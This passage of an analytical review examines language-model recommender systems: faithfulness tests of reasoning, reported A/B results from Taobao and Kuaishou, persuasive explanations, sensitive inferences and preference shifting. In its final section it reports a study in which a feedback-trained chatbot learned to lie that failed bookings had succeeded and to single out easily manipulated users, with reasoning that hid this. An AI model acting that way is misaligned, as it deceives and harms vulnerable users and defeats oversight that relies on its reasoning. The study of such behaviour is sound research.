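Changing that sentence alone may not be enough, because later sentences in the trace could still mention fishing reels. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a method for auditing AI agents, replaces one step with a contradictory one and has the agent redo everything after it, so the change can affect the rest of the reasoning as well as the answer.

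The test also needs a control, since any change to the text might disturb the output. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a placebo edit that changes the text but not its meaning. Suppose 12 of the model's top 30 items for Lin are fishing gear. If contradicting the sentence leaves 3 of them and rewording it leaves 11, the sentence's meaning affected the recommendations. If both edits leave 11, the model was basing its fishing recommendations on something other than that sentence.

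That paper's tasks include arithmetic, where a program can work out exactly how the answer should change. A program can't do this for recommendations. An experimenter can predict that Lin should get less fishing gear, but not which shoes should replace it.

He and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test. Given the prepared rationales for beauty products, their model put the right item in its top five 11.65 percent of the time. Removing the right item's category from the text lowered that figure to 5.40 percent, while removing five random words instead lowered it only to 9.50 percent.

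This shows that text can strongly influence the choice, even though He and colleagues argue that it usually has little effect on item codes. But a rationale that names the category reveals much of the answer. Without the category name, the model did about as well as the one trained without rationales, at 5.33 percent. The rest of the explanation, which was supposed to describe the user, seems to have added very little.

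*Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. Its system, PROVE-REC, first turns a user's history and reviews into a few short claims, such as "prefers comfort" or "avoids short battery life", and cites the purchases or reviews that support each one. The model then recommends an item using only the claims and the cited evidence, so it can't draw on the rest of the history.

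To measure a claim's influence, the team deletes it and leaves the evidence in place. Each item has a score *s*, and the margin *M* is the gap between the item the user really chose and its strongest competitor in a sample of other items:

$$M = s_{\text{chosen}} - \max_{i}\, s_i, \qquad \Delta = M_{\text{with claim}} - M_{\text{without claim}}$$

Suppose the reel scores −1.0 and the best alternative scores −1.2, so the margin is 0.2. If deleting "looking for fishing gear" changes both scores to −1.1, the margin falls to 0 and Δ is 0.2. A positive Δ means the claim helped the chosen item.

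In a version of the system not specially trained for this purpose, deleting a claim reduced the margin in only 52 to 53 percent of cases across three data sets, when chance alone would give about 50 percent. Hiding the evidence a claim cited weakened the claim more than hiding a comparable purchase did in only 51 to 52 percent of cases, which is also close to chance. The model barely depended on the claims or the evidence they cited, even though the claims read like reasons backed by evidence.

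Hou and colleagues then trained the model so that deleting a claim would reduce the margin and hiding its evidence would weaken the claim. After training, deletion reduced the margin in 82 percent of cases for groceries, 80 percent for tools and 73 percent for Yelp businesses. On groceries, the average reduction rose from 0.018 to 0.244, while the effect of reformatting the claims fell from 0.041 to 0.019. Accuracy also improved, with PROVE-REC putting the right grocery item in its top ten 6.59 percent of the time, compared with 6.08 percent for the same kind of model without claims.

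This is good evidence that engineers can make stated preferences matter without losing predictive accuracy, but it also suggests that they shouldn't expect this to happen by default. The untrained model may have ignored a claim because the evidence already contained the same information. If a review praises a headset's comfort, "prefers comfort" adds little. But Lin would still have a problem if a shop let her delete "likes running shoes" and kept showing the model all her past purchases, because the model could infer the preference again. The shop would need to hide the purchases too or add an explicit rule.

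Deleting a claim also doesn't show whether the model interprets it correctly. Lin might want to change "prefers running shoes" to "avoids running shoes", and PROVE-REC's results don't include that test. That test matters because, in Spotify's experiment, a request for no electronic music clearly influenced the recommendations but moved them in the wrong direction.

On a large platform, the experiment has to compare the pages that people would see before and after an edit, with a reworded version as a control, because another model may determine what reaches the page. In OneRec-Think, a fast model without access to the traces chooses the final item. On Taobao, the ranking model orders the items retrieved using the language model's tags. An edit could therefore remove most of the fishing gear from Lin's top 30 and leave the six items on her screen unchanged.

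A claim that strongly influences recommendations can still work against the user. Hou and colleagues say their test doesn't establish whether a preference is correct, and their training favors claims that help predict what people chose. For Jun, the collector, this training might give "prefers limited editions" a strong influence and "wants to save money" hardly any. But if he could delete the claim about limited editions, along with the purchases behind it, the shop would probably change what it showed him.

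## What the tests measured about users

Taobao and Kuaishou judge their intent-inferring systems mainly by live A/B tests. The table gives the relative changes reported in *RecGPT Technical Report*, *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report*, *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report*, *OneReason Technical Report*, and the papers on RecGPT-Mobile by Zhang and colleagues and OneRec-Think by Liu and colleagues. For V2 and V3, the RecGPT team reported results for product recommendations separately from those for the whole feed, which also contains ads and livestreams.

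| System | Traffic and duration | Baseline | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecGPT-V1 | 1% per group; one month, with results for four days | Taobao's existing recommender | CTR +6.33%, product page views +9.47%, cart additions +3.91%, users who click each day +3.72%, time on items +4.82%, diversity of categories clicked +6.96% and shown +0.11% |
| RecGPT-V2, products | 1% per group; two weeks | V1 | CTR +3.01%, page views +3.64%, cart additions +3.47%, completed purchases by value +2.11%, gross sales +3.39%, novelty exposure +11.46% |
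| RecGPT-V2, whole feed | Same test | V1 | CTR +1.50%, page views +1.29%, cart additions +0.99%, completed purchases by value +0.34%, gross sales +1.53%, novelty exposure +4.49%, retention +0.04% (14 days) and +0.05% (30 days) |
| RecGPT-V3, products | 1% per group; duration not given | V2 | CTR +0.98%, product page views +3.08%, number of purchases +3.10%, gross sales +7.51% |
| RecGPT-V3, whole feed | Same test | V2 | CTR +1.00%, product page views +1.28%, number of purchases +1.97%, gross sales +3.97%, daily active users +0.56% |
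| RecGPT-Mobile | Tens of millions of users, split not given; one month | Not given | Clicks +1.8%, payments +2.7%, gross sales +2.5% |
| OneRec-Think | 1.29% in the test group; one week | Kuaishou's live model | Time in app +0.159%, watch time +0.169%, video views +0.150%, follows +0.431%, forwards +0.758%, likes +0.019% |
| OneReason | 5% per group; ten days | Existing system for part of Kuaishou's local-services advertising | Ad impressions +10.332%, revenue +8.234% |

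### What each system had to beat

Of the three main RecGPT versions, only V1 was tested against the recommender that Taobao used before RecGPT. V2 was tested against V1, and V3 against V2, so their gains are improvements over an earlier intent-inferring system. Multiplying the three CTR gains into a total of about 10.6 percent would be misleading, because V1's test covered only the most active third of users and the team added more language-model routes to V1 before V2 replaced it.

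The case for intent inference on Taobao's home page therefore depends heavily on V1's test. The team describes a month-long experiment, but the published results cover only June 17 to 20, 2025, a period that includes one of China's biggest online sales, on June 18. Both groups shopped during the same sale, so the comparison is fair, but the effect could differ in an ordinary week. V1 also attached a short written explanation to products, and some of the extra clicks may have come from that text rather than from better recommendations.

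The figures in the V2 report are inconsistent. The abstract gives gains of 2.98 percent in CTR and 3.71 percent in page views, while the introduction and results table give 3.01 and 3.64 percent, a trivial difference. But the conclusion gives a 4.05 percent gain in completed purchases, almost twice the 2.11 percent in the results table. For RecGPT-Mobile, the payment gains on the four pages have a simple average of 2.4 percent, slightly below the 2.7 percent that Zhang and colleagues report.

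### What counts as a benefit to the user

V1's team divided its measures into "user experience" and "platform benefits". User experience included time spent on recommended items and the variety of product categories, while platform benefits included clicks, page views and cart additions.

Time spent on a page is an ambiguous measure of a shopper's experience. Lin might spend twelve minutes on fishing reels because the page offers several good ones and she enjoys comparing them, or because none is quite right and a better page would have let her finish in two. V1's dwell time would rise equally in both cases.

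OneRec-Think's main measure is time spent in the app. Liu and colleagues note that the industry considers gains of 0.1 percent substantial, and they found significant gains in repeated experiments. For someone who spends 100 minutes a day on Kuaishou, a 0.159 percent gain is just under ten seconds, which they would not notice. Across 300 million such people, it adds up to about 800,000 hours a day, which matters to the company.

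The smaller measures are mixed evidence of whether people valued the extra time. Forwards rose by 0.758 percent, and sending a video to a friend takes some thought. Likes rose by only 0.019 percent while video views rose by 0.150 percent, so people liked a slightly smaller share of what they watched. Neither forwarding nor liking a video is close to a considered judgment of it. The audit of Twitter's ranking showed that people can spend more time on a feed without clearly preferring what is in it.

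For OneReason, Kuaishou reported only ad impressions and revenue. The company used the model to retrieve ads directly and to pass its predictions to the faster OneRec model. Retrieval alone raised impressions by 0.940 percent and revenue by 4.528 percent, so revenue per impression rose about 3.6 percent, possibly because the ads suited people better. Combining both uses produced the largest reported gain, but it raised impressions by about a tenth and lowered revenue per impression by about 1.9 percent. The results do not show whether users welcomed the extra ads.

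### When a purchase is better evidence than a click

A purchase is the best evidence of what someone wants when the item has a clear use, the buyer keeps it, and the price is high enough to make them think before buying. Jun's new kettle meets all three conditions, but his figurines don't, because they have no clear use.

V1's team reported cart additions but not purchases. Cart additions rose by 3.91 percent and product page views by 9.47 percent, so the share of page views that led to a cart addition fell by about 5 percent. Many of the extra visits were probably idle browsing. The later versions didn't have this problem. In V2's test, cart additions for products rose almost as fast as page views, and in V3's test, purchases rose slightly faster than page views.

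V3's results also count against a simple version of the critics' prediction. Its engineers rewarded the model for predicted clicks, yet CTR for products rose by only 0.98 percent, the smallest gain among the product measures. The number of purchases rose by 3.10 percent and gross sales by 7.51 percent. If the model had only learned to attract clicks, CTR would probably have risen more than purchases and sales.

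However, sales rose faster than the number of purchases, so the average order was worth about 4.3 percent more. The RecGPT team takes the sales figures as a sign that V3 matches people's intent to buy, but the figures would also fit a system that steers people toward more expensive products. For example, Lin might be delighted with an $80 reel, or she might have been just as happy with a $60 one.

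V2's report gives a rare hint about purchases that people reverse. It defines gross sales as including returns and separately reports the value of completed purchases. For products, gross sales rose 3.39 percent, while the value of completed purchases rose 2.11 percent. If the two measures differ only by orders that shoppers returned or never completed, the value of those orders grew faster than the value of the purchases people kept.

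Suppose that under V1 shoppers placed orders worth $100 and completed $80 of them. Under V2, orders would rise to $103.39 and completed purchases to $81.69. The value of orders not completed would grow from $20 to $21.70, or by about 8.5 percent, compared with 3.39 percent for orders overall. The 80 percent completion rate is invented, and people return things for many reasons, including the wrong size. But a return is a more direct sign of regret than anything else in these tests, and the team could publish the actual return rate.

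### When a return visit is better evidence

Return visits have an advantage over purchases because they can reflect the whole visit, including a purchase the user later regretted. They are most informative when people have good alternatives and come back after an impulse has had time to fade, as Agarwal and colleagues assumed in their model of return visits.

V1's team interprets its 3.72 percent rise in daily clicking users as better retention. That measure counts people who click at least once a day, so it can rise when visitors who used to scroll past start clicking, even if nobody visits more often. V3's 0.56 percent rise in daily active users is better evidence, since it means people in the test group used the app on slightly more days. How much better depends on how long the test ran, because curiosity about a changed page could bring people back for a week but probably not for three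 months.

Only V2's team reported retention over a fixed period, and the gains were tiny. Suppose 80 percent of shoppers normally come back after 14 days. A relative gain of 0.04 percent raises this to 80.032 percent, or about three more people in every 10,000. The typical size of a difference that arises by chance between two equal groups, called the standard error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

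where *p* is the return rate and *n* is the number of people in each group. With a return rate of 80 percent and 3 million shoppers per group, the standard error is 0.033 percentage points, about as large as the gain itself. A higher return rate or larger groups would make the result more convincing, but V2's report gives no margin of error. It also doesn't explain how a two-week test produced a figure for 30-day retention.

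People can also visit a shop less often because it served them well. If Jun's page had shown him the jacket repair kit, he would have had one less reason to come back for a jacket. Steady retention together with fewer returned orders might be a better sign of good service than rising retention alone.

### More categories clicked, but hardly more shown

The RecGPT team had criticized ordinary recommenders for limiting people to a narrow range of goods, so measuring variety directly tests its case. In V1's test, the diversity of the categories people clicked on rose by 6.96 percent, and the team concluded that the system had reduced the "filter bubble effect". But the diversity of the categories shown on the page rose by only 0.11 percent, so people were clicking on more of nearly the same range of goods.

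Some increase would follow from the extra clicks alone. If a page covers *C* equally attractive categories and someone clicks on *n* products at random, the expected number of different categories clicked is

$$D = C\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{C}\right)^{n}\right]$$

With 20 categories and 10 clicks, *D* is about 8.0. Product page views rose 9.47 percent in V1's test, and raising the number of clicks by the same percentage brings *D* to about 8.6. That 7.1 percent gain nearly matches the one the team reported, with no change in what the page offers. Real clicks are not random, and other assumptions would give different figures, but the team would need to compare people who made the same number of clicks to show that V1 had broadened their interests.

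V1 has better evidence of variety among sellers. The team grouped products by popularity and found that page views were spread more evenly across the groups than under the old system, with less popular products getting more of them. Click-through rates also varied less between popular and unpopular products. The team left absolute values out of the published charts for commercial reasons, so the size of the shift is unclear, but its direction is consistent with their argument about popular goods.

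V2's novelty exposure rate is the share of recommended items the user has not interacted with before. It rose by 11.46 percent for products, enough to raise the share of unfamiliar items on a page from 50 percent to about 56 percent. This is a real change in what people see, unlike V1's change in categories shown. But a fifth pair of running shoes counts as novel if Lin has never tapped on that pair, so the measure can't distinguish a new interest from another product that serves an old one.

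V3 added semantic IDs, which cover fewer categories than tags, but its team reported no live measure of novelty or diversity. In an offline comparison, when the team left ordinary text and other general-purpose data out of V3's training, the number of product categories its tags covered fell from 41.7 to 32.5 per user. This supports the idea that general knowledge broadens recommendations.

### Varied lists that resemble one another

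*When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from the cable company Comcast, compared user profiles written by a language model with a much simpler kind of profile. In data on 10,000 users of a streaming platform, it found that each person's page can become more varied while different people's pages become more alike.

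For the simpler profile, a text encoder turns the title and description of each film, show or sports program the person has watched into a list of numbers, and the system averages the lists. For the written profile, a language model summarizes the person's viewing history, and the same encoder turns the summary into a list of numbers. An identical scoring network then ranks about 240,000 titles for each profile, so any difference in the results must come from the profiles.

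The researchers built the profiles from the earlier part of each person's history and tested them on the last tenth. They classed about 18 percent of users as explorers, meaning that no title in the last tenth of their history had appeared earlier. The table shows how the written profile, based on the full history, performed relative to the average.

| Measure, top 10 recommendations | All users | Habitual users | Explorers |
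|---|---|---|---|
| Share of later viewing captured | −30.7% | −31.7% | +18.7% |
| Accuracy weighted by rank | −26.9% | −27.8% | +31.5% |
| Variety within each list | +4.2% | +4.1% | +4.3% |
| Share of catalog shown to anyone | −79.8% | −78.3% | −74.0% |
| Novelty | −17.8% | −17.5% | −18.9% |

The results for explorers support inferring intent before recommending. A summary describes themes that can lead to something new, while an average stays close to the titles a person has already watched. The explorers' 18.7 percent gain was not statistically significant, but their rank-weighted gain was, and so were their gains in both accuracy measures over the top 100 recommendations.

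The average probably does better for habitual users partly because it returns them to titles they already know. That is useful on a streaming service, where people finish series and rewatch favorites, but it would matter less in a shop, because Lin is unlikely to buy the same fishing reel twice. The share of people who behave like explorers could therefore be much higher on Taobao than on a streaming service.

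The loss of coverage is harder to dismiss, because it affected explorers too. With written profiles, the system recommended only about a fifth as many different titles across all users. The titles were also more popular. Sabouri and colleagues measure novelty as

$$\text{Novelty} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} -\log_2 p_i$$

where *K* is the number of titles on the list and *p* is the share of users who have watched a title. If one user in 1,024 has watched it, its novelty is 10. A fall of 20 percent brings that to 8, which corresponds to one user in 256. A fall of about that size, as in this study, would therefore make a typical recommendation four times as popular if it started at 10.

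Sabouri and colleagues suggest that language models learn from text that discusses popular titles far more often than obscure ones, so their summaries shift toward popular content. They did not test whether the shift comes from writing the summary or from encoding it. If they are right, a language model could bring back the bias toward popular goods that RecGPT's designers hoped it would remove. V3's comparison is consistent with this, since tags made different shoppers' recommendations more alike than semantic IDs did.

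The study doesn't refute V1's results on less popular products. It tested only one way to use a written profile, and only offline. That method compressed each person into one list of numbers and used no information about similar users, whereas RecGPT writes dozens of tags per person and combines them with behavioral data. V2's rise in novelty exposure is also compatible with the study, because the two measures differ. A hit series that Lin has never opened counts as novel in V2's test but scores low in the streaming study. Taobao could check for the problem by publishing how many different products each system recommends across all its users.

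*When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, concludes that simple averages remain "a robust default". A platform could reserve written profiles for likely explorers, who tend to have shorter and more varied histories. But recommendations based on written profiles lean most toward popular titles, and these users are the most open to unfamiliar ones.

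### Evaluators in place of users

V1's team also ran what it called a user experience investigation, covering 500 randomly selected active users. Evaluators, rather than the users themselves, judged whether the recommendations were repetitive. They went through each user's history in chronological order, looked at the lists from the old and new systems, and judged them "from the user's perspective". A judgment counted only if three evaluators agreed.

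The repetition rate fell from 37.1 to 36.2 percent, a difference of four or five lists if the rate refers to 500 lists. The share of lists with similar products grouped together in the top four positions fell more, from 27.7 to 25.3 percent. Ads accounted for some of the remaining repetition, and excluding them increased the overall improvement from 0.88 to 1.57 percentage points.

Less repetition is usually welcome, and requiring three people to agree makes the judgments more reliable. But like the annotators who checked RecGPT's interests, the evaluators knew only what the log contained. On the evening when Lin needs a present, they would find a page with ten fishing reels repetitive, though it might be exactly what she wants.

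Google came closer to asking users directly. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a large video platform that removes videos the viewer has reported as a bad experience, groups the rest of the viewer's history by topic, and has a language model write short labels for the viewer's interests, along with related topics to explore. Wang and colleagues report that viewer satisfaction and exploration rose in live tests, and that surveyed users were highly satisfied with the accuracy of the descriptions.

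The survey is better evidence that a language model can describe people in terms they recognize than an evaluator's guess would be. But it measures how accurate the description is, and Jun could accept "limited-edition figurines" as accurate without wanting to see more of them.

Researchers do not appear to have published any test of an intent-inferring recommender in which they asked people afterward whether they regretted a purchase or were glad, on reflection, to have seen an item. Companies may have run such tests privately. Practical obstacles don't explain the gap, since the video platform Kuaishou already asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" after about 0.5 percent of views, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026).

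Fewer than 2 percent of those viewers respond, but a large platform could still collect enough answers. Suppose shoppers regret 20 percent of what they buy from the old page, and a shop wants to know whether a new system has raised this to 21 percent. A common rule of thumb for the number of answers needed from each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where *p* is the rate of regret and δ is the change to detect. This gives about 26,000 answers per group. At a 2 percent response rate, the shop would have to ask about 1.3 million buyers in each group, which is feasible for a company that runs tests on 1 percent of Taobao's traffic. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, so the shop would also have to check that the new system hadn't changed who responds.

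## Explanations and inferred needs: help or persuasion

The RecGPT team added short product explanations to V1 to answer the shopper's question "why is this product recommended to me". A good answer could help Lin spot a mistake in what the system inferred about her. But a shop could also use the text beside a product to advertise it.

### Reasons written in advance

Taobao's home page has too many visitors for a language model to write a new explanation each time a product appears. *RecGPT Technical Report* describes how V1 prepares explanations in advance. The system takes an interest such as outdoor travel, finds the product categories that match its item tags, and pairs the interest with products in those categories. A language model writes an explanation for each pair, and the system stores it in a table. When a product appears on someone's page, the system looks up an explanation that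 fits both the product and one of the person's interests.

This saves a lot of computing, but the explanation doesn't depend on how the product was chosen. The writing model receives only the interest, the date and a description of the product. If Taobao's older retrieval methods pick a reflective vest for Lin because other people who bought her shoes also bought the vest, the system can still attach a line about night running. V1's explanation can't influence the recommendation, as a reasoning trace might, because the system looks it up afterward.

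The instructions call for six to ten Chinese characters with some wit. They allow metaphors and puns but forbid invented features, exaggerated claims and stock slogans. If the product has no reasonable connection to the person's interests, the model writes about the product's qualities instead, so some explanations give no personal reason.

Reviewers checked each explanation for relevance, factuality, clarity and safety. For a backpack recommended to someone interested in outdoor travel, they would accept a line calling it a companion for mountains and rivers. They would reject a line about carrying office documents, which ignores that interest, or a claim that the bag is fireproof and lasts forever. They would also reject a line that addresses "MsZhang" by name and urges her to buy quickly during a limited-time offer. The team describes this last example as a privacy leak and a hard sell,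 so V1's checks did exclude some kinds of persuasion.

### From four criteria to seven

After V1 had been live for some time, the team found its explanations generic, repetitive and slow to reflect the season. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* adds timeliness, informativeness and attractiveness as criteria. It defines attractiveness as "the emotional appeal and persuasive power of the explanation" and, in an appendix, as the ability to arouse curiosity and engagement.

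V2 also writes in two steps, first producing a style guide for the product, shopper and season, then an explanation that follows it. For a children's toy offered to a parent during the holidays, the guide might specify a playful caption with a "naive or gentle tone to create emotional connection". The resulting caption is "Spins like a blue butterfly in the air." It is charming and gives some idea of what the toy does, but the parent doesn't learn why the toy was recommended.

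In reinforcement learning, an explanation earns its reward for meeting annotators' standards only if its wording is varied enough:

$$R_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \frac{160}{n_i + 1}$$

Here *L* is the number of words in the explanation, and *n* is how many of the last 160 explanations contain word *i*. A word that appears in 79 of them scores log 2, or about 0.69, while a word that appears in only one scores log 80, or about 4.38. This scoring keeps the captions varied but penalizes plain reasons. "Because you searched for fishing reels" is useful to Lin, but a system that gave every shopper a reason in this form would repeat the same words and score poorly.

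The table shows the share of explanations that human raters accepted. The two reports used different criteria, so the V1 figures are not comparable.

| Writer | Criteria | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | V1's four | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | V1's four | 92.7% |
| RecGPT-V1 | V1's four | 95.8% |
| RecGPT-V1 | V2's seven | 36.03% |
| RecGPT-V2 | V2's seven | 40.73% |

V1's acceptance rate fell from 95.8 to 36.03 percent, probably more because the test was stricter than because the writing got worse. V2's rate is 4.7 percentage points higher than V1's, a relative gain of 13.0 percent. The V2 report's introduction instead gives a gain of 77.6 percent, which would imply an acceptance rate of about 64 percent, but none of the report's results tables support that figure. About three in five of V2's explanations still fall short of the team's own standard.

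Training also relies on model judges that often disagree with people about explanations. The best judge agreed with human annotators on which explanations were better 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for item tags. People can reasonably differ over whether a caption is attractive, but whether a tag names a real product is a factual question.

### How much the wording can do

*Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) measured how written reasons affected behavior on YouTube Music. It describes a shelf in the app that recommends music people haven't heard. Gemini, Google's language model, sorts a person's full listening history into groups by taste, proposes unfamiliar artists for each group and writes a reason for each artist. The old shelf used templates such as "For Fans of" followed by an artist's name.

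In a two-week A/B test, engagement with the shelf rose by 22.43 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.93 to 27.93 percent. A measure of discovery rose by 8.07 percent, but its interval runs from 0.90 to 15.24 percent, so the true gain could be very small.

The team then switched off parts of the system one at a time. Removing the written rationales while keeping the same songs and layout reduced engagement almost as much as removing the whole system. Removing only the new artist suggestions had no clear effect on engagement. Discovery fell somewhat in both cases. Most of the engagement gain therefore came from the text rather than from better choices of music.

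Liu and colleagues conclude that the rationales lower a "trust barrier" to unfamiliar artists. This is plausible, since someone who learns that a singer shares the sparse sound of a favorite album has a real reason to listen, and trying a song takes only a few minutes. But engagement would also rise if the rationales were simply good advertising. The system also attaches rationales to songs that other models retrieved, as long as the artist appears in the listener's profile. Such a rationale may describe a genuine similarity without being the reason the song was chosen.

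Gemini sometimes invented artists, including one called Gavin DeBardeleben, so the system removes any name that it can't match to Google's database of real entities. This check confirms that the artist exists, but not that the rationale describes the artist's music correctly.

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) separates information from persuasion more clearly. In its experiment, 529 people chose instant coffee or hotels from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. Some explanations covered only those preferences. Others added facts about sustainability, stated plainly, framed persuasively, or accompanied by a statement about what other people do.

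The plain facts improved people's opinion of the explanations but left their choices essentially unchanged. Framing the same facts raised the share of sustainable choices to 69 percent, and invoking other people's behavior raised it to 67 percent. People were no less satisfied with their choices. Here the persuasion served an environmental goal, but a shop could use the same techniques to sell the coffee with the highest profit margin.

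Taobao could run a similar comparison. Suppose 10 percent of shoppers click on a reel with no caption, 12 percent with a plain statement of the reel's features, and 17 percent with a caption from V2 that contains the same facts. Information would account for 2 percentage points of the increase and style for the other 5. Shoppers might still be glad of the extra clicks due to style, but Taobao could not attribute them to a better-informed choice.

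### What an honest reason would need

Halimeh and colleagues list seven aims that researchers have identified for explanations, including transparency about why an item appeared, effectiveness in helping people choose well, and persuasiveness. An explanation can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others, so high uptake of recommendations doesn't show that their explanations helped people choose well.

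An explanation should at least be accurate about the item. V1's factuality check covers this, and reviewers can compare a caption with the product's description. "Cushioned for marathon distances" would pass if the shoes on Lin's page had that cushioning, and would be easy to correct if they didn't.

The explanation should also be accurate about why the system chose the item, which none of V2's seven criteria requires. The caption "For your next marathon" is relevant because it fits Lin's interests and the shoes. But if the shoes are on her page because a ranking model gave them a 12 percent chance of a tap, the caption leaves out the main reason. "Discounted, and similar to shoes you've tapped on before" would be less appealing but more useful, because she could see that the shop was responding to her taps and ask it to stop.

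Accuracy on both points still isn't enough. Jun, the figurine collector, could buy a figurine because of a completely truthful caption and regret it. To test for later endorsement, researchers would have to find out what people think of their choice once they have had time to reflect and know what influenced it.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses a design that comes close. Participants browsed a catalog of real e-books and picked one to receive. Some used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot instructed to steer them toward sponsored books. The researchers then told participants about the sponsored books and let them choose again.

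A shop could adapt this by telling some buyers how it selected a product and wrote the caption, then offering a free exchange. An exchange would be stronger evidence than a click, though some buyers might exchange the product out of annoyance at the shop, and others might keep a poor choice to avoid admitting a mistake.

### Babies, health and money

The RecGPT team's examples often involve parents. V1 offered the woman in Hangzhou a bath sensor captioned "Temperature control for mom's peace of mind". V2 offered the mother in Tianjin a lotion captioned "Quench Your Little One's Skin". *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* describes a production case in which the system updated a shopper's baby-care note to cover solid food and early education.

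Parents could benefit a lot from such inferences. A baby's needs change every few months, and a parent with little sleep may be glad not to search for the next size of diaper. But the same inference identifies someone who is tired, worried about doing things wrong and buying unfamiliar products. The caption "Mom's peace of mind" explains what the sensor is for and also appeals to that worry. If the system is wrong and the woman has no baby, the caption reveals a mistaken inference that would otherwise have stayed hidden from her.

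Inferences about health are even more sensitive. *OneLatent* (2026), a paper on compressing a recommender's reasoning into latent tokens, gives an example in which the model inferred that a user was interested in men's health, sensitive to price and likely to want a consultation. It also estimated how close the user was to becoming a customer. A clinic could use these inferences to offer affordable care to someone who needs it, but a seller of dubious treatments could equally use them to reach a worried man when he is likely to buy.

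RecGPT's safety criterion requires that explanations contain no sensitive or personal information. This spares people embarrassing captions on screens that others might see, but it doesn't limit what the system infers or uses. It also makes honest explanations hardest to give when the inference is most sensitive. A man might see a supplement with a cheerful line about autumn, without knowing that the system has inferred he may have a health problem. A private profile page that he could edit would be a better place to disclose this inference than a caption.

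Chinese law, which governs Taobao and Kuaishou, addresses part of the problem. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats health information and the data of children under 14 as sensitive, and companies that rely on consent to process such information must ask for that consent separately. Companies that market to people through automated decisions must also offer an option that doesn't target personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also require platforms to let users select or delete the tags that describe them, and prohibit platforms from building models that induce addiction or excessive consumption.

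A memory note labeled "Infant Care" looks much like one of these tags, but it is less clear how the rules apply to latent tokens or to a persona that the system writes for a single request. The ban on inducing excessive consumption could protect Jun, but enforcing it would require evidence about which purchases people consider excessive, which platforms don't publish.

A similar system in the European Union would be subject to several laws. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of health data, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the regulation's protection of sensitive data also covers information that reveals it indirectly. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for targeted ads, and it requires the largest platforms to offer a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The AI Act prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities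 due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but only if they distort behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. Recommending an unnecessary bath sensor is unlikely to cause that much harm.

### Recommenders that change what people want

A caption may influence a single purchase, but daily influence from a recommender could change a person's tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A system that maximizes engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move people toward those preferences.

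In one simulation, users' preferences changed with what they saw. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove the users toward the same narrow set of preferences. A myopic recommender, which considered only the next choice, had a similar but weaker effect.

People's tastes also change without any interference, so the team needed a baseline. They estimated how preferences would develop if users saw random items, and called this the natural shift. They then measured how much a recommender's apparent success depends on having changed the user:

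$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t \cdot u_t \;-\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\right]$$

Here *x* is the item the user chooses at time *t*, *u* describes the user's preferences under the recommender, and *u* with the label "safe" describes what those preferences would have been under the natural shift. Suppose Jun values a new figurine at 0.9 after months of seeing figurines on his home page, but would have valued it at 0.5 if the page had been random. Each figurine he chooses then adds 0.4 to *D*.

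By this measure, the long-term recommender did 35 percent worse than the myopic one, which did 40 percent worse than a recommender that the team penalized for shifting preferences. A high *D* is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm, since someone who came to love jazz through a music app would also have a high score.

The simulation is much simpler than Taobao or Kuaishou, and Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. RecGPT and OneReason also resemble the myopic recommender more than the long-term one, because their rewards depend on predicted clicks or the user's next few interactions. That weakens the incentive to change people, but the recommendations can still change them. V3's memory can't distinguish the changes its recommendations caused from other changes. If they draw Lin into collecting vintage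 reels, the system will record a new interest and treat it as evidence of who she is.

### Models that find the vulnerable few

Language models add another risk, because they can adapt their words to each person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to get positive feedback from simulated users. It learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model had already been safety-trained.

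In one test, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and earlier conversations, and it behaved well with almost everyone else, so the harm would be hard to see in an overall average. If a shop's explanations manipulated 2 percent of a million shoppers, they would manipulate 20,000 people without changing the typical shopper's experience.

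Using model judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. Its reasoning also became distorted to justify whatever had earned high rewards, so platforms that rely on reasoning traces to detect manipulation may miss it.

The setting that Williams and colleagues studied differs from Taobao's. Their users were simulated, some of them were unrealistically easy to manipulate, and the chatbot held conversations instead of writing captions. V2's explanation model also learns from annotators' standards rather than from shoppers' responses, so training doesn't directly reward it for identifying who is easily persuaded. That could change, because V1's plan to train on user feedback also covered the model that writes explanations. Such a system would be much closer to the one in the study.

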